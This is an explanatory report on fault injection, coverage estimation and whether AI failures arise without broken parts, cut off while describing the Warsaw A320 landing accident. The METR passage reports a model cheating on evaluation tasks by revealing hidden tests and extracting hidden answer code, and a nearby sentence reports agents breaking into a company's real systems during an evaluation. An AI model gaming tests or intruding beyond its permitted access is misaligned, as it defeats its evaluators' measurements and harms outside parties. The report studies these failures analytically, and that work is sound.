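# Fault injection and AI failures that have no broken part

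## How fault injection works and what a fault model is

Fault injection tests a system by deliberately breaking something in it and observing what happens. An engineer flips a bit in a computer's memory, holds a chip's pin at the wrong voltage or adds a bug to a program, then records whether the rest of the system detects the damage, contains it or fails too. Engineers use the method on computers that must keep working when a part fails, such as those that run railway signals or fly aircraft. Its use for AI is less settled. According to one argument, many AI failures involve no broken part, so fault injection cannot reproduce them. In these cases, the argument goes, the trained model computes exactly the function that training gave it, and the harm comes from an input or a goal that nobody foresaw. Judging this argument requires being precise about what a fault is and what an engineer learns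 by injecting one.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system's service as its behaviour as its users perceive it. Service is correct when it implements the system's function, which is what its makers intend the system to do. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

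Suppose a memory cell sticks at 1 in the electronic controller that sets a car's brake pressure. The stuck cell is a fault, and it stays dormant until the program uses that cell. If the cell holds the bit worth 128 in a stored wheel speed, a true speed of 2 km/h reads as 130, and that wrong value is an error. If the pressure command then comes out wrong and the car does not slow as it should, the controller has failed. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the bad value before using it or other copies of the value outvote it. The labels also depend on what counts as the system. The memory chip, considered alone, has failed, and its failure is a fault in the controller.

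Avižienis and his co-authors describe a second kind of failure, in which a service meets its specification but the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". Suppose the brake specification requires the controller to release any wheel that locks while the car is moving, and nobody thought of deep gravel, where a locked wheel digs in and stops the car sooner. On gravel, the controller follows its specification, the car travels too far before stopping, and by this definition the service has failed. They attribute such cases to specification faults, and add that people may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences, so failures can be "subjective and disputable". Under this wide definition, one could call a badly chosen training goal a fault, which is an objection to the argument about AI. The definition leaves open whether anyone could inject such a fault.

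### A campaign in four sets

A dependable computer may run for years between failures, so waiting for natural ones is impractical. *The Art of Fault Injection* (Benso and Di Carlo, 2011) gives this as the reason for speeding faults up artificially. The standard description of how to do it is in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993), which characterises a campaign by four sets. F holds the faults to inject. A holds the activations, the work the system does during the test, without which a fault might lie dormant. R holds the readouts, the raw record of what happened in each run. M holds the measures the experimenters compute from the readouts.

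Their own campaign shows what goes into each set. It targeted a four-computer prototype of Delta-4, a European design for a fault-tolerant network. Each computer had a network controller with built-in self-checks, and a faulty controller was supposed to take its computer off the network instead of sending garbage to the others.

- For F, the experimenters forced a 0 or a 1 onto the pins of 86 chips on one network controller, up to three pins at a time. Most of these faults were intermittent, with some transient and some permanent ones.
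- For A, the four computers exchanged two types of message traffic in various patterns.
- For R, current sensors showed whether a forced pin had produced an error, and the testbed recorded whether the faulty computer left the network and whether the other three went on communicating correctly.
- For M, they worked out the share of runs that ended in each outcome, along with mean times such as the delay between an error and its detection.

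The group ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, which took about ten weeks of machine time. In a typical set of runs, 93% of the injected faults took effect as errors. The group left the other 7% out of the calculation because they produced no errors for the protective mechanisms to respond to.

The first version of the design tolerated 85.02% of the faults that took effect. It tolerated 90.32% with a later release of the communication software, and 99.55% with duplicated self-checking hardware and another software release. Arlat and colleagues credit the last gain mainly to the hardware, because the newest software made no significant difference when they tried it on the old controller. The runs also showed that some faults disconnected healthy computers from the network along with the faulty one. A model drawn up in advance might have left this out, and the group had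 to add it to its mathematical model of the system.

### What a fault model must state

The set F comes from a fault model, which defines the type, place, time and duration of each fault. For the brake controller, the model might specify that one bit of working memory inverts at a random moment during a stop and stays inverted until the program next writes to it. Benso and Di Carlo calculate the size of the resulting fault space as the number of fault types times the number of locations times the number of possible moments. With 64 kilobytes of memory and a ten-second stop divided into milliseconds, the single type "one inverted bit" gives about five billion possible experiments, so experimenters run only a sample.

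The way experimenters choose which faults to inject affects the result. If they sample uniformly over the program code, an instruction that runs once gets the same weight as one that runs thousands of times, although a fault in the latter probably matters more. The tool also limits the choice. Software injection can alter only the locations that program instructions can reach. Simulating a circuit lets experimenters alter any part of it, but the result is only as accurate as the simulation. Some experimenters skip the underlying fault and write a wrong value directly into the system, which is called error injection.

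Benso and Di Carlo, who admit to having made most of the mistakes their paper lists, give two reasons why the inverted bit is the most popular fault model. The good reason is that radiation flips more bits as circuits shrink. The other is convenience. The experimenter stops the program, flips the bit and lets the program run on, whereas a permanent fault needs something to hold the wrong value in place whenever the program writes a new one.

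### Random and systematic failures

Safety engineers sort failures by whether anyone can assign them a rate. The usual reference is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the standard's definitions in full. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time and results from hardware degradation, or as Ladkin puts it, "your kit breaks." A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, so it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation will remove it. The standard's examples include mistakes in the safety requirements, so the car on gravel has suffered a systematic failure.

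In equipment with many parts, random failures occur at predictable rates, though nobody can predict when any one of them will happen. According to the standard, accurate statistics are not possible for systematic failures because the events that lead to them are too hard to foresee. The distinction is not always clear. Morgan (2018), in a reply to Ladkin, called the definition of random failure incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that flip a bit in memory even though nothing has degraded. Engineers can still measure how often such flips occur, and fault injection calculations need only that rate.

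Fault injection can also induce systematic failures. According to a note in the standard, which Ladkin reproduces, one can do this by simulating the cause, for instance by planting a programming mistake. The test shows whether the system survives that mistake, but not how often programmers make it. This limitation matters because many failures have systematic causes. An overview of the standard by the IEC (2022) cites a study of 34 incidents with control systems, in chemical plants and machinery among other places, which traced 44% of them primarily to the specification. The sample is small and covers only accidents that somebody thought worth investigating. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, roughly estimate that in ordinary computer systems such as transaction servers, development faults cause about 60% of failures and physical faults about 20%, half of them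 internal and half from outside interference. For larger, closely controlled systems such as airliners and telephone networks, they attribute only 15–20% of failures to development faults and 40–50% to operators' mistakes, though they remark that many of those mistakes also result from development faults.

### Coverage

The main measure of a campaign is coverage: the probability that the system handles a fault correctly, given that a fault from the fault model has taken effect. If n injected faults took effect and the system handled k of them, the estimate is

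ĉ = k / n

and, for large samples, an approximate 95% interval is

ĉ ± 1.96 × √( ĉ(1 − ĉ) / n ).

Suppose the makers of the brake controller inject 10,000 bit flips. Of these, 9,000 take effect, and the controller handles 8,910 of those correctly, say by restoring the value from a second copy or by falling back to plain unassisted braking. Coverage is 8,910 / 9,000 = 0.99. The standard error is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 9,000), or about 0.00105, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.99 plus or minus 0.002.

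The coverage fraction excludes the 1,000 flips that had no effect. Counting them as successes would give 0.991, a small error here. But if only 1,000 of the 10,000 flips had taken effect and the controller had handled 910 of them, the same mistake would have raised coverage from 0.91 to 0.991.

A coverage figure says nothing yet about how often cars fail to brake. For that the engineer multiplies the rate at which such faults take effect, λ, by the share that goes unhandled:

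rate of unhandled faults = λ × (1 − c).

If bit flips take effect in the controller 10⁻⁵ times an hour and 1% of them go unhandled, the unhandled rate is 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ an hour, or one in ten million hours of driving. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would have about thirty such events a year. The formula assumes that the outcome depends only on how the system handles the first fault. Arlat's group argues that this is reasonable for most fault-tolerant systems, where an unhandled fault is a far greater danger than running out of spare parts.

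The prediction depends on 1 − c, the share of faults that go unhandled, so a small uncertainty in a high coverage becomes a large one in the prediction. In the best Delta-4 version, 18 of 4,019 effective faults were not tolerated, and the 95% limits on the coverage were 99.34% and 99.70%. The unhandled share at the lower limit is more than twice the share at the upper limit. Under the group's more optimistic assumptions, the network would run 2,000 times as long as a single computer before its first failure, but the limits on coverage alone gave a range of 800 to 4,000 times.

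The Delta-4 limits are also unevenly spaced around the estimate, whereas the simple formula would have spaced them evenly. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which gets worse as coverage nears 1. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) re-examined its validity for such experiments. If the system handles every injected fault, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which cannot be right. After 9,000 effective faults and no misses, one can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 3,000 would slip through.

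Pooling results from different parts of a system can also mislead. Arlat and Moraes, in *Collecting, Analyzing and Archiving Results from Fault Injection Experiments*, give the example of a system with three modules that each receive 150 faults. The system detects 100 faults in the first module, 110 in the second and 140 in the third, or 78% overall. But the first module, which is the worst protected, accounts for 80% of the faults that occur in service, the second for 15% and the third for 5%. Weighted by those shares, coverage drops to 69%.

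### What a performance score leaves out

Test driving would show the makers of the brake controller how well it brakes, but almost nothing about how it handles bit flips. At 10⁻⁵ effective faults an hour, a thousand hours of driving would contain an average of 0.01 faults. Removing the second copy of the wheel speeds would not change the average stopping distance. Benso and Di Carlo point out that benchmark programs can rate performance but not dependability, which shows only once something has gone wrong. Coverage is a probability conditional on a fault, and ordinary use contains too few faults to estimate it. Fault injection supplies the missing faults, but it requires a fault that can be introduced from outside without changing anything else.

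Candidates for such a fault in learned systems range from flipped bits in a model's stored numbers to bad goals that researchers deliberately train into a model. Four questions help judge each one.

A fault model must state each fault's type, place, time and duration. Without these, there is no population of faults to sample from, others cannot repeat the experiment, and any failure rate lacks a clear denominator.

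Arlat and Crouzet (2003) define representativeness as the plausibility of a fault model with respect to actual faults, and suggest judging it by the errors that injected faults produce. An engineer who only wants to find holes in the protection can use any fault that exposes one, but estimating how well the protection will work in service requires faults like those in service. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) shows that coverage is an average over a particular mix of faults and inputs, so changing the mix could in principle move it anywhere between 0 and 1. Popov and Strigini think estimates from radiation tests carry over to service well enough, because a stronger beam with the same mix of particles only makes the same faults come faster. They see no such assurance for design mistakes, because injected programming mistakes may be nothing like the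 ones programmers really made, and tests that use them may rank the best of several products worst.

Testers call the difficulty of telling a right response from a wrong one the oracle problem. For hardware faults it is often easy to solve, since one can run the same input on an undamaged unit and compare. Even then, the verdict may depend on the observer. Arlat and Moraes describe runs in which a system raises an error code and then delivers a wrong result anyway. Someone who looks at the first event classifies the run as "detected", while someone who cares about the result classifies it as "failed". The problem is harder for a system whose correct output nobody has written down, because there may be nothing to compare with.

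The results of a fault injection campaign should vary independently of ordinary task performance. If systems that do better on normal work always do better under injection too, and by the same margin, the campaign has only measured competence again. Popov and Strigini show that ordinary performance can be a poor guide to safety in conventional software. They consider a main program watched by a checker, a smaller program that raises an alarm at wrong outputs, and prove that a more reliable main program does not guarantee fewer undetected failures. For example, one version might fail on 100 demands in a million, with the checker flagging 99 of those failures. An improved version might fail on only 10, but the checker, designed around the old version's mistakes, might flag none. The improved version would do better on ordinary tests but let through 10 undetected failures instead of 1.

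## The argument that learned systems fail without a broken part

Suppose the makers of the brake controller add automatic braking. They install a camera and a neural network that has learned from labelled photographs to detect pedestrians, and the controller brakes whenever the network reports one. One evening, the network does not report a person crouching in the road to tie a shoelace, and the car does not brake. The makers check the electronics afterwards and find no damage. Whether the network worked correctly depends on which of three meanings of "correctly" they use.

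### Execution, training and behaviour

A trained network performs a fixed calculation. Its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, determine its output for each input. This mapping from inputs to outputs is called the learned function.

The makers may mean that the hardware computes the function the trained weights encode, which this report calls sound execution. A damaged memory chip prevents sound execution, and experimenters can also prevent it deliberately. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight of a language model and left the damage in place for a whole task, while the software and tools around the model stayed fault-free.

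People who say a learned system failed without a broken part may mean that its training was sound, so its weights are what the training procedure should have produced. A programming mistake that attached labels to the wrong photographs would make the training unsound. Sound training is a loose criterion, because training has no single right result. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the car industry's functional-safety standard, that training can produce different weights even from the same training set. An engineer can therefore check the program, the data and the settings, but has no correct set of weights to compare the result with.

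Or they may mean that the learned function does what people wanted ("wanted behaviour"), which here is to report everyone in the car's path.

The network in the car can be trained and run correctly and still not behave as wanted. Suppose the training program ran as written and every photograph had the right label, but the photographers worked mostly on pavements and crossings, where people stand or walk. The network gives the crouching figure a score of 0.08, and the controller brakes at 0.5, so the car does not brake. Comparing outputs with an undamaged unit, which makes hardware faults easy to identify, would show no difference, because that unit would also compute 0.08.

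The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for bears. Presumably the bear photographs did contain more snow, in which case the system had learned something true about its data. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) defines an unintentional failure as one in which the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Similarly, according to *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024), a wrong classification does not necessarily point to a bug in the program, because a statistical model cannot guarantee perfect accuracy.

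### The four steps

The argument that fault injection cannot reach such misses runs like this:

1. A fault injection campaign measures how a system responds to a stated set of faults.
2. Each fault in the set is a departure from a specification, such as a memory cell that should hold 0 and holds 1.
3. Many harmful outputs of learned systems come from an intact learned function whose specification is missing or incomplete.
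4. So no fault in the set corresponds to those outputs, and the result of the campaign is silent about them.

A fault injection campaign can include an input that the undamaged system gets wrong without counting the error as a failure. The campaign's activations, meaning the work that the system does during the test, could include the image of the crouching pedestrian. The experimenters would first run the image on the undamaged network and record "no pedestrian". They would then flip a bit, run it again and get the same answer. Because the answer did not change, they would file the run under faults that had no effect and leave it out of the coverage calculation.

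Testers could instead compare each answer with a human label. The undamaged network would then fail before they injected any faults, so they would be doing ordinary testing.

Arithmetic shows how much the silence can matter. In the brake controller, bit flips take effect 10⁻⁵ times an hour, and at a coverage c of 0.99 the controller leaves 10⁻⁷ an hour unhandled. Now suppose that the network, with nothing broken, causes 10⁻⁴ hazardous misses an hour. If all these events are equally serious, and too rare to coincide much, then

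total rate = 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵ × (1 − c).

At a coverage of c = 0.99, the total rate of dangerous events is 1.001 × 10⁻⁴ an hour. Raising coverage to 0.999, which might take an expensive redesign, lowers the rate by about 0.09%, to 1.0001 × 10⁻⁴. For the same million cars, that reduces the number of dangerous events from 30,030 a year to 30,003, while improving the network by 1% would prevent 300 a year.

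The figure of 10⁻⁴ is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. If the network missed only 10⁻⁸ pedestrians an hour, the same improvement in coverage would cut the total by about 82%. So the argument shows only that nobody can tell from the coverage figure whether coverage is important in cars with learned parts. The rate of misses also depends on the mix of streets, people and weather, so it changes when the car moves to another town, whereas radiation flips bits at much the same rate in any street.

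### Is the specification really missing?

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, compare a program that computes taxes with a system that writes captions for photographs. A tax return is right or wrong, and nobody would accept a program that got it right for only 98% of users. No rule settles which caption is correct, and human judges disagree. Developers use machine learning for captions because they have no specification to program from. One wrong answer from the tax program is a bug, but developers expect some wrong answers from a learned model, and for some hard problems they would be happy if 30% were right. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), researchers usually suspect that a model with 100% accuracy has fitted its training data too closely and will do badly on new data. According to the same paper, many experts would as readily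 call misclassification a feature of machine learning as a bug.

A fault model has to state where a fault is, and this is also hard without a specification. Kästner and his co-authors take an example from earlier work by Nushi and colleagues on a captioning system with three learned parts. The first lists the objects in a photograph, the second proposes sentences that contain them, and the third picks the best sentence. For a photograph with no blender in it, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The first part had reported a blender with low confidence, the second had proposed a sentence in which the blender sits, and the third had chosen that sentence despite the low confidence. Each part did somewhat badly, but none did anything that its makers had ruled out.

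Another photograph poses a harder problem for fault injection. The system's caption mentioned a teddy bear on a computer, although the picture contained no computer. When the researchers replaced the detector's list with a perfect one, the caption got worse and mentioned a person who was not there. An injection experiment uses the undamaged system as its standard of good service, but that standard may be a poor one when the system is a chain of learned parts that compensate for one another's usual mistakes.

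Kästner and his co-authors do not think this puts learned models in a separate category. Most ordinary software has informal or weak specifications, or none, and engineers manage by working out what a part should do when they need to know. The car on gravel is an example, since its programmed controller followed an inadequate specification. The third step of the argument therefore also applies to much software that isn't learned, and the difference is how much of the behaviour anyone could write down if asked.

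It seems that pedestrian recognition can be specified only in part. Salay and colleagues take up an earlier suggestion that it may be inherently unspecifiable, since people learn such categories partly from examples, but they think partial specifications are still possible. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, the car can discard any report of a taller one. The National Academies treat the data as the specification of a learned component and conclude that it will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. For scenes between the collected examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, roughly that a scene halfway between two known scenes should get a response halfway between theirs.

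A partial specification gives the tester something to inject. The tester can feed a report of a ten-foot pedestrian into the filter and check whether the filter discards it. The tester can also write a rule that a person the network detected in one frame should not vanish in the next, and then delete a person from a frame. Missing the person with the shoelace breaks neither rule, because the network never reported anyone there.

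### Inputs that nobody labelled, goals that nobody wrote down

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that some wrong answers come from sound learning. Adversarial examples are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, although the network changes its answer. Many researchers had treated them as glitches. Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that a trained network put each one in a wrong class, then labelled each photograph with that class. To a person the labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. They trained a new network only on these photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, where it did far better than guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that really do go with the classes. The first network had learned regularities that exist in the data but that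 people do not notice, which is roughly what it was trained to do.

Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year by building adversarial examples that did not carry such patterns. Networks trained on them learned almost nothing about ordinary photographs. So some adversarial examples are quirks of one particular network. This limits the claim that Ilyas and colleagues made about the data, but it does not show that any part was broken, because a quirk that appears when the training program runs as written on correctly labelled data is still part of the learned function.

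Later work has not removed the problem. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter them within set limits. According to the National Academies, it had not risen much above 70% on a well-established benchmark by 2025. Mathematical guarantees exist for restricted kinds of alteration, but the methods that provide them do not scale to large networks.

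The case for goals is more recent. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reviewed the evaluation before publication. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment, or uses strategies that the task disallows, to get a better score. In one task the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. In another the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

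The time horizon estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts. If METR counts them as failures, as it usually does, the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks have no data left. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, well outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

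The model was the same in all three calculations. The results of 11 hours and 270 hours differ because the calculations used different rules for what counts as success, and METR could not have learned which rule to use by flipping bits in the model's weights.

This is weaker evidence of an intact learned function than the imaginary pedestrian, though. METR did not examine how OpenAI had trained the model, and its post leaves open whether a training mistake caused the cheating. The post mentions the model's own propensities and adds that prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can change the rate. A plausible explanation is what Siva Kumar and colleagues list as reward hacking, in which the reward that designers state differs from the one they intend. The test environment also had real bugs, which the model exploited, and fixing them would have stopped those tricks without changing the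 model. Such behaviour can also extend beyond a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Calling the specification the fault

An obvious reply is that the specification was broken in all these cases. The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues supports this reply because it includes specification faults. It also treats human developers and their tools as an environment that can introduce faults into a system before anyone uses it. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) defines a machine-learning bug more broadly, as any difference between a component's existing and required behaviour. By that definition, the missed pedestrian is a bug no matter how well the training went.

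Salay and colleagues apply the same thought to goals. They imagine a car that learns by trial and error and loses points for driving too close to other cars. It might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers the distance. They write that such hazards may be new but "can be traced to faults", in this case in the reward function, so the existing safety standard covers them.

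If this usage is right, the word "intact" in the third step is wrong. The usage is defensible, although others, such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, hold that software does not fail at all. Car makers use a separate term, functional insufficiency, for gaps of this kind. The choice of word matters less than whether it identifies something the experimenter can inject.

The missing photographs fit into a fault model fairly easily. The type is an omission, the place is the training set, the time is before training, and the duration is until somebody retrains the network. But the makers cannot inject this fault, because it is already present in every run of the campaign, with or without an injected bit flip, and they have no version of the network without it for comparison.

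The makers can inject an omission of the same kind. They could remove every photograph of a cyclist, retrain the network, and find out whether the rest of the car copes when the network misses cyclists. Researchers who alter training data on purpose do similar things, and the experiment would produce a coverage figure for omissions. But the makers can only inject omissions they have thought of, and if they had thought of people who crouch, they would have photographed some. Popov and Strigini's doubt about injected programming mistakes, that they may be nothing like the mistakes programmers really make, is even stronger for injected omissions. Retraining also produces a different network from the one in the car, so the experiment mainly tests the safeguards around the network and the checks that the makers run before release.

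The wide definition therefore weakens the argument. The claim that "no fault in the set corresponds to those outputs" is too strong, because one can plant omissions and bad rewards. But the makers still cannot know how well the planted faults resemble the ones they overlooked, and without that knowledge they cannot use a coverage figure to predict anything about how the system will perform in service.

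Calling the gap a fault does help in other ways. Avižienis and colleagues list four means of making a system dependable: preventing faults, tolerating them, removing them, and forecasting how many remain and what they will do. If the label points to the training set, developers know where to look when they want to prevent or remove faults. But coverage belongs to tolerance and forecasting, and for those the label provides neither a population of omissions to sample from nor a rate.

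Sometimes the broken part is flawed data. The National Academies describe how people annotate images for object recognition by drawing a box around each object and giving it a class. A missing box, a badly placed box or a wrong class can harm performance. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, cite an analysis of five datasets of software bugs in which between 20% and 71% of the labels were inaccurate. A wrong label is a good candidate for a fault because it has a type and a location, and anyone can insert one deliberately. It also means that the training was not sound.

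However, correct labels would not have saved the person in the road, because every photograph was already labelled correctly. Salay and colleagues call a trained model "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and of the learning algorithm. The National Academies list causes of failure that remain even when every label is correct. For example, statistical learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by making more mistakes on rare cases, and it performs worse when those cases become common, as when a veterans' hospital uses an imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital. It is hard to measure how many failures come from bad labels and how many from having too few correctly labelled examples of some cases, because one miss can have both causes.

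### Wrong output is wrong output

Salay and colleagues have another objection, about failures, that does not depend on how a fault is defined. They grant that learned components have faults of their own, in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set. They count a neuron that randomly changes its connections as only an ordinary fault in the software that runs the network. But a learned component's own faults can only raise its rate of incorrect outputs, and most software also fails by giving an incorrect output for some input. They conclude that failure analysis is no different for a learned component than for a programmed one. They also checked the 75 software techniques that the standard specifies and put fault injection among those that still apply, since a tester can break links in a network or change its weights at random.

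A brake controller receives the same "no pedestrian" signal whether a flipped bit or a pedestrian's unfamiliar posture caused the error. A tester can write that wrong answer onto the wire between the neural network and the controller, a technique called error injection, and watch how the rest of the car responds. The test is informative even though nobody knows what causes the misses.

A tester who randomly changes a network's weights treats the original trained network as correct and counts any departure from it as damage, so the test doesn't count mistakes already in the trained weights.

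Error injection can overestimate how well a safeguard works, because testers inject errors at random moments while real errors depend on the scene. Salay and colleagues, for example, suggest fitting a car with redundant pedestrian recognisers that use different models and training sets, so that a disagreement reveals a likely miss. Suppose the makers install recognisers A and B and test them by suppressing A's reports at random moments. B detects the pedestrian 99 times in 100, so the makers record a coverage of 0.99. In service, A misses people who crouch. B's training photographs, like A's, were taken on pavements, and B misses half of the same people, so the coverage for real misses is 0.5. If A misses 10⁻⁴ pedestrians an hour, the test result implies 10⁻⁶ dangerous events an hour, but the actual rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times as high. Choosing better test moments would require a list of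 scenes that are hard for both recognisers, and that list would again leave out the scenes that nobody has thought of.

### What the tools simulate

Broken parts are not rare in AI systems, however. Yu and colleagues mention a report by Meta of more than 100 failures during the training of the language model OPT-175B, and they also mention 173 ChatGPT outages in 2023. Their survey of 160 papers and code repositories compares the failures that researchers have recorded with the faults that existing tools can simulate, in six layers of an AI system. The totals from their comparisons are as follows.

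| Layer | Types of failure listed | Types that some tool simulates | Examples that no tool simulates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service that users contact | 9 | 7 | defective code, wrong configuration |
| Model | 10 | 10 | none |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | 6 | 2 | misuse of the framework's functions, poor performance |
| Toolkit for programming the chips | 11 | 6 | use of memory already freed, lost links between chips |
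| Platform that schedules the work | 11 | 5 | memory leaks, wrong access rights |
| Hardware and network | 10 | 6 | running out of memory, a chip that drops off the bus |

Tools simulate 36 of the 57 failure types and leave out 21. Some types are much more common than others, so the tools could miss a much larger or smaller share of actual failures than 21 in 57. One study in the survey found that running out of memory on the graphics chip, which no tool simulates, caused 65% of the failures specific to deep-learning jobs.

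Almost all of the 21 failure types that no tool simulated are broken parts in the everyday sense, or mistakes in code and settings, and somebody could write tools for them. The argument about learned functions predicts a different gap, in which some failures are missing from the list altogether, and the model layer is the place to look for them. The ten types listed there are all flaws in the training data or poor choices by developers, such as an unsuitable learning rate or loss function, and tools simulate every one. The list has no entry for a properly trained network that learned the wrong thing. Yu and colleagues do mention hallucinations, the fluent false statements that language models produce, as a possible failure of the service layer, but they don't include them among the nine types they list for that layer. The tools' full coverage of the model layer therefore includes mistakes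 in training but not unwanted behaviour from a properly trained model.

The service layer contains evidence on the other side. Yu and colleagues count data drift and adversarial attacks among the faults there that tools can simulate, and neither needs a broken part. Data drift means that the inputs in use differ from those in training. A tool for adversarial attacks computes a small alteration to an image that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, within a size limit the tester sets in advance. The tester has therefore specified the type and size of the alteration, so something like fault injection can find some failures of an intact learned function. This works because the rule that a tiny alteration should not change the answer replaces the missing specification. The rule does not cover the crouching pedestrian in the road, because a crouching person differs from a standing one by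 more than a tiny alteration.

Nobody appears to have repeated the count since 2024, but researchers have found ways to lengthen the lists. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) used a language model to write faults for OpenStack, a large cloud-computing program. These faults caused a wider range of failures than those from a tool with a fixed catalogue, though the fixed tool gave more control and more repeatable results. Using a language model makes a list depend less on what its makers happened to think of. The method suits software that more or less works before any faults are planted.

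The new tools for agents, which are language models that act by calling other software, mostly inject faults outside the model. *AgentCheck* (2026) offers twelve types of fault, all of which change the reply that software sends back to the agent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) simulates the failures of a production environment, borrowing from chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing failures in systems that are in use. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) injects faults into the messages between agents, the calls to the language model and the calls to other software, and its developers are still working on faults in memory and coordination. Yu and colleagues had asked for more ambitious tools that simulate failures of language understanding, reasoning and generation. The closest method in their survey is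 the prompt attack, in which a tester adds text to a prompt, or rewords it, to change a language model's output. Like an altered image, such a prompt can make an undamaged model give a wrong answer.

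## Accidents without component failure in systems theory

Safety engineers dealt with accidents involving undamaged machinery long before neural networks were trained to brake cars. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) retells a case from an English chemical plant where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the program should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and left the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the air.

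Leveson uses the term "system accident" for cases in which every part, including the program, met its specification. She contrasts these with component failure accidents, in which one or more parts break. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, uses the more descriptive name "component interaction accident". The older term, "system accident", comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it more narrowly. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow wrote about separate failures that combine in unforeseen ways, while their own account also covers accidents in which all the parts work.

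Fault injection could have found the English accident, with some luck. Suppose the water takes five minutes to reach its full rate in a ten-hour batch. A tester who injects a low-oil signal at random moments would hit that dangerous period on average once in 120 runs, or about four times in 500. To notice the problem, the tester would also have to watch the reactor's temperature, because the program would respond to the signal as specified in every run.

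### Reliability without safety, and safety without reliability

Leveson defines reliability as the probability that a component's behaviour will satisfy its specification over time and under given conditions. An engineer can establish the reliability of a single valve on a test bench. Safety depends on what the valve is connected to, so a valve that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another. The program in the English plant was reliable, but it was unsafe to use there.

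A component can also fail without causing an accident. For example, a railway signal might turn red whenever it loses power. If the power cuts out every week, the signal is unreliable and delays many trains, but it causes no collisions as long as drivers stop at red. That safety still depends on the rest of the system. Leveson argues that people under pressure to produce gradually change their working habits in ways that reduce the safety margin. Drivers who see a false red every week may start to ignore it.

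Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by adding spares, but a second computer with the same instructions would have left the English plant's cooling water at the same low rate. Spare parts and added safety features can also cause problems themselves. Leveson cites flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software. All the software problems came from the code that managed the redundancy, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. Dulac and colleagues mention the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant.

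### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw in heavy rain, killing one of the six crew and one of the 64 passengers. The official accident report, in a transcription published by the University of Bielefeld (1996), describes how the aircraft's landing logic delayed its braking.

An A320 slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, engine reversers that redirect thrust forwards, and ground spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the ground. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air, so the automatic systems let them deploy only when there was evidence that the plane had landed. The reversers required the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs to be compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg. The spoilers required either the same compression or a wheel speed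 above 72 knots on both sides.

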